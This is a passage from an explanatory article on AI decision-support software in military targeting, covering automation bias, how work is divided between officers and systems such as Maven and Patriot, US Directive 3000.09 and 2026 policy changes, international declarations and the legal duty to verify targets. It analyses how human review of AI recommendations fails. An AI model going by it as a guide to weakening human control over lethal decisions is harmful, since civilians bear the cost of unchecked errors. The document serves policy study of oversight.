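Some officers object to the delay such checks cause. David Deptula, a retired general quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, recalled that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days. He thinks these tools would not apply in a war with China, where the US might face thousands of targets a day. But the Iran campaign began at about that pace, and one of its first targets was a school beside a base. Checking the 58 flagged records in the example, at half an hour each, would take 29 hours of staff time, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000.

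### Three ways to divide the work

Designers also choose whether the person or the machine proposes the target.

| Arrangement | Errors it favours | Errors it reduces | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine recommends and a person approves | Commission errors, and omission of whatever the machine did not mark | Targets lost because nobody had time to look | Searching large volumes of imagery, with time to check each result |
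| A person decides and the machine objects | Expectation-driven errors when people dismiss the objection, and omission errors when the machine is silent | Commission errors | Planned strikes on buildings |
| The machine acts unless a person stops it | False positives that nobody stops in time | Misses caused by slow human decisions | Defence against missiles |

Maven mostly follows the first arrangement. When approval also links sensor to weapon, as in the trials Rozouvan describes, there is less opportunity to correct a hasty approval. Patriot's automatic mode follows the last arrangement, which suits defense against incoming ballistic missiles but contributed to the loss of two friendly aircraft in 2003.

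Having software object to targets that people choose looks attractive for planned strikes if people heed the objections. Suppose a person working alone chooses ten wrong targets in every 100, and software objects to eight of them. If people heed half of the objections, six wrong targets remain. If they heed nine in ten, about three remain. Now suppose instead that software proposes 100 targets, of which five are wrong, and the person approving them catches one. Four wrong targets remain, which is better than when people heed half of the objections but worse than when they heed nine in ten.

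How often people heed objections will depend on how many are false alarms and on whether a commander who needs targets quickly can dismiss them. The database warnings bypassed before the Minab strike were objections of this kind.

The calculation also leaves out the number of strikes. A person who has to find each target works more slowly, which limits both strikes and mistakes.

### US rules and their gap

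The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with rigorous testing of hardware and software. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which probably explains the gap on decision support. It covers software inside a weapon that finds targets and alerts an operator, but it appears not to cover a separate platform that ranks a thousand buildings for approval, even though that platform's output may determine what the weapon hits.

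The boundary is getting harder to draw. If a platform passes an approved target straight to a weapon, the combination is arguably a semi-autonomous weapon system that needs the directive's reviews. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours updating the directive's definitions of autonomy over replacing them.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. It calls for reliable, controllable systems, standard testing methods and training on AI's limitations. It does not mention automation bias or direct the Pentagon to bring decision-support systems under the directive. The deadline was 3 September,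 and the Pentagon may since have replaced the 2023 text.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Hegseth about this gap. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", and which civilian-harm staff were responsible for the risks of such software.

Congress may close part of the gap. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement,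 a ban that could apply to software such as Maven. The bill doesn't define "appropriate human judgement", and it had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

The record-keeping clause may be more useful than the one on judgement. Central Command has said it did not know whether Maven played a role in a fatal strike in 2024. Investigators could start to distinguish automation bias from a shortage of time if they had records of what the software proposed, what the officer opened and how long the review took.

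American allies have their own wording for the human role. Britain, for example, asks for "context-appropriate" human involvement. Such phrases let one policy cover both a missile defence crew and a planner with a week to decide, but they give neither a way to judge whether their own review was adequate. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, compares several countries' wording and offers five draft procedures for units to use until formal doctrine appears.

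### International commitments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration also covers decision-support systems, which Directive 3000.09 appears to leave out.

The declaration is not legally binding, and nobody inspects whether the training takes place or works. States could comply by giving a lecture, although the trials suggest that experiencing actual failures is more useful. In February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign a separate declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain.

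Talks on autonomous weapons also continue at the United Nations in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement and is due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Its drafts have included training for users and measures to reduce automation bias. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

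Those drafts cover only weapons that can identify or select targets and engage them without human intervention, a narrower scope than their language on bias implies. They would not cover a system such as Maven or Lavender, in which a person approves each strike, although automation bias is a problem mainly where a person still makes the decision.

### The duty to verify

The law of war already applies to all of this software. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Article 52 requires attackers to presume that a school or house is in civilian use when its use is in doubt. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but customary law also requires all feasible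 precautions.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so the duty to check targets grows as checking gets easier. When comparing a target with public maps took an analyst a day, a commander could plausibly call it impractical for 1,000 targets. If software can do it in seconds, that claim is much weaker. For the same reason, it is harder to justify striking a fixed building without a recent image.

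Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, argues that if an AI-assisted process makes verification harder because it rewards speed, the military is failing to meet an existing obligation. Commanders usually set the pace for planned targets, so lack of time is a weak reason for not checking them.

The text of these duties did not change in 2026, though the UN fact-finding mission on Iran applied them to Minab and found serious failures of verification. The law does not specify how long a review should take or how independent a second source must be. Hudson notes that the Red Cross has recommended reviewing AI systems after attacks and retesting or suspending them when their reliability is in doubt. He wants a binding rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause could put a military at a disadvantage during a war,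 but it could be limited to the type of target or data involved in the error.

### What human approval secures

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised during the Iran war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported. Such a rule prevents software from starting an attack alone, gives someone the authority to refuse, and identifies a person whom investigators can question.

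A rule requiring an officer's signature does not give that officer time, separate evidence or any view of what the software left out. An officer can satisfy it in 20 seconds or by approving everything, and it has no effect on a mistake that the officer and the software both make. If superiors treat the signature as proof of a check, they may cut other reviewers and leave the approving officer with more responsibility and less help.

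A stricter rule would specify what the officer must do before signing. It could require the officer to open an image no more than 90 days old, record a judgement before seeing the software's, and consult at least one source that did not supply the target record. Most of this could be checked in the software's log, and planting errors would show how often the review finds a mistake.
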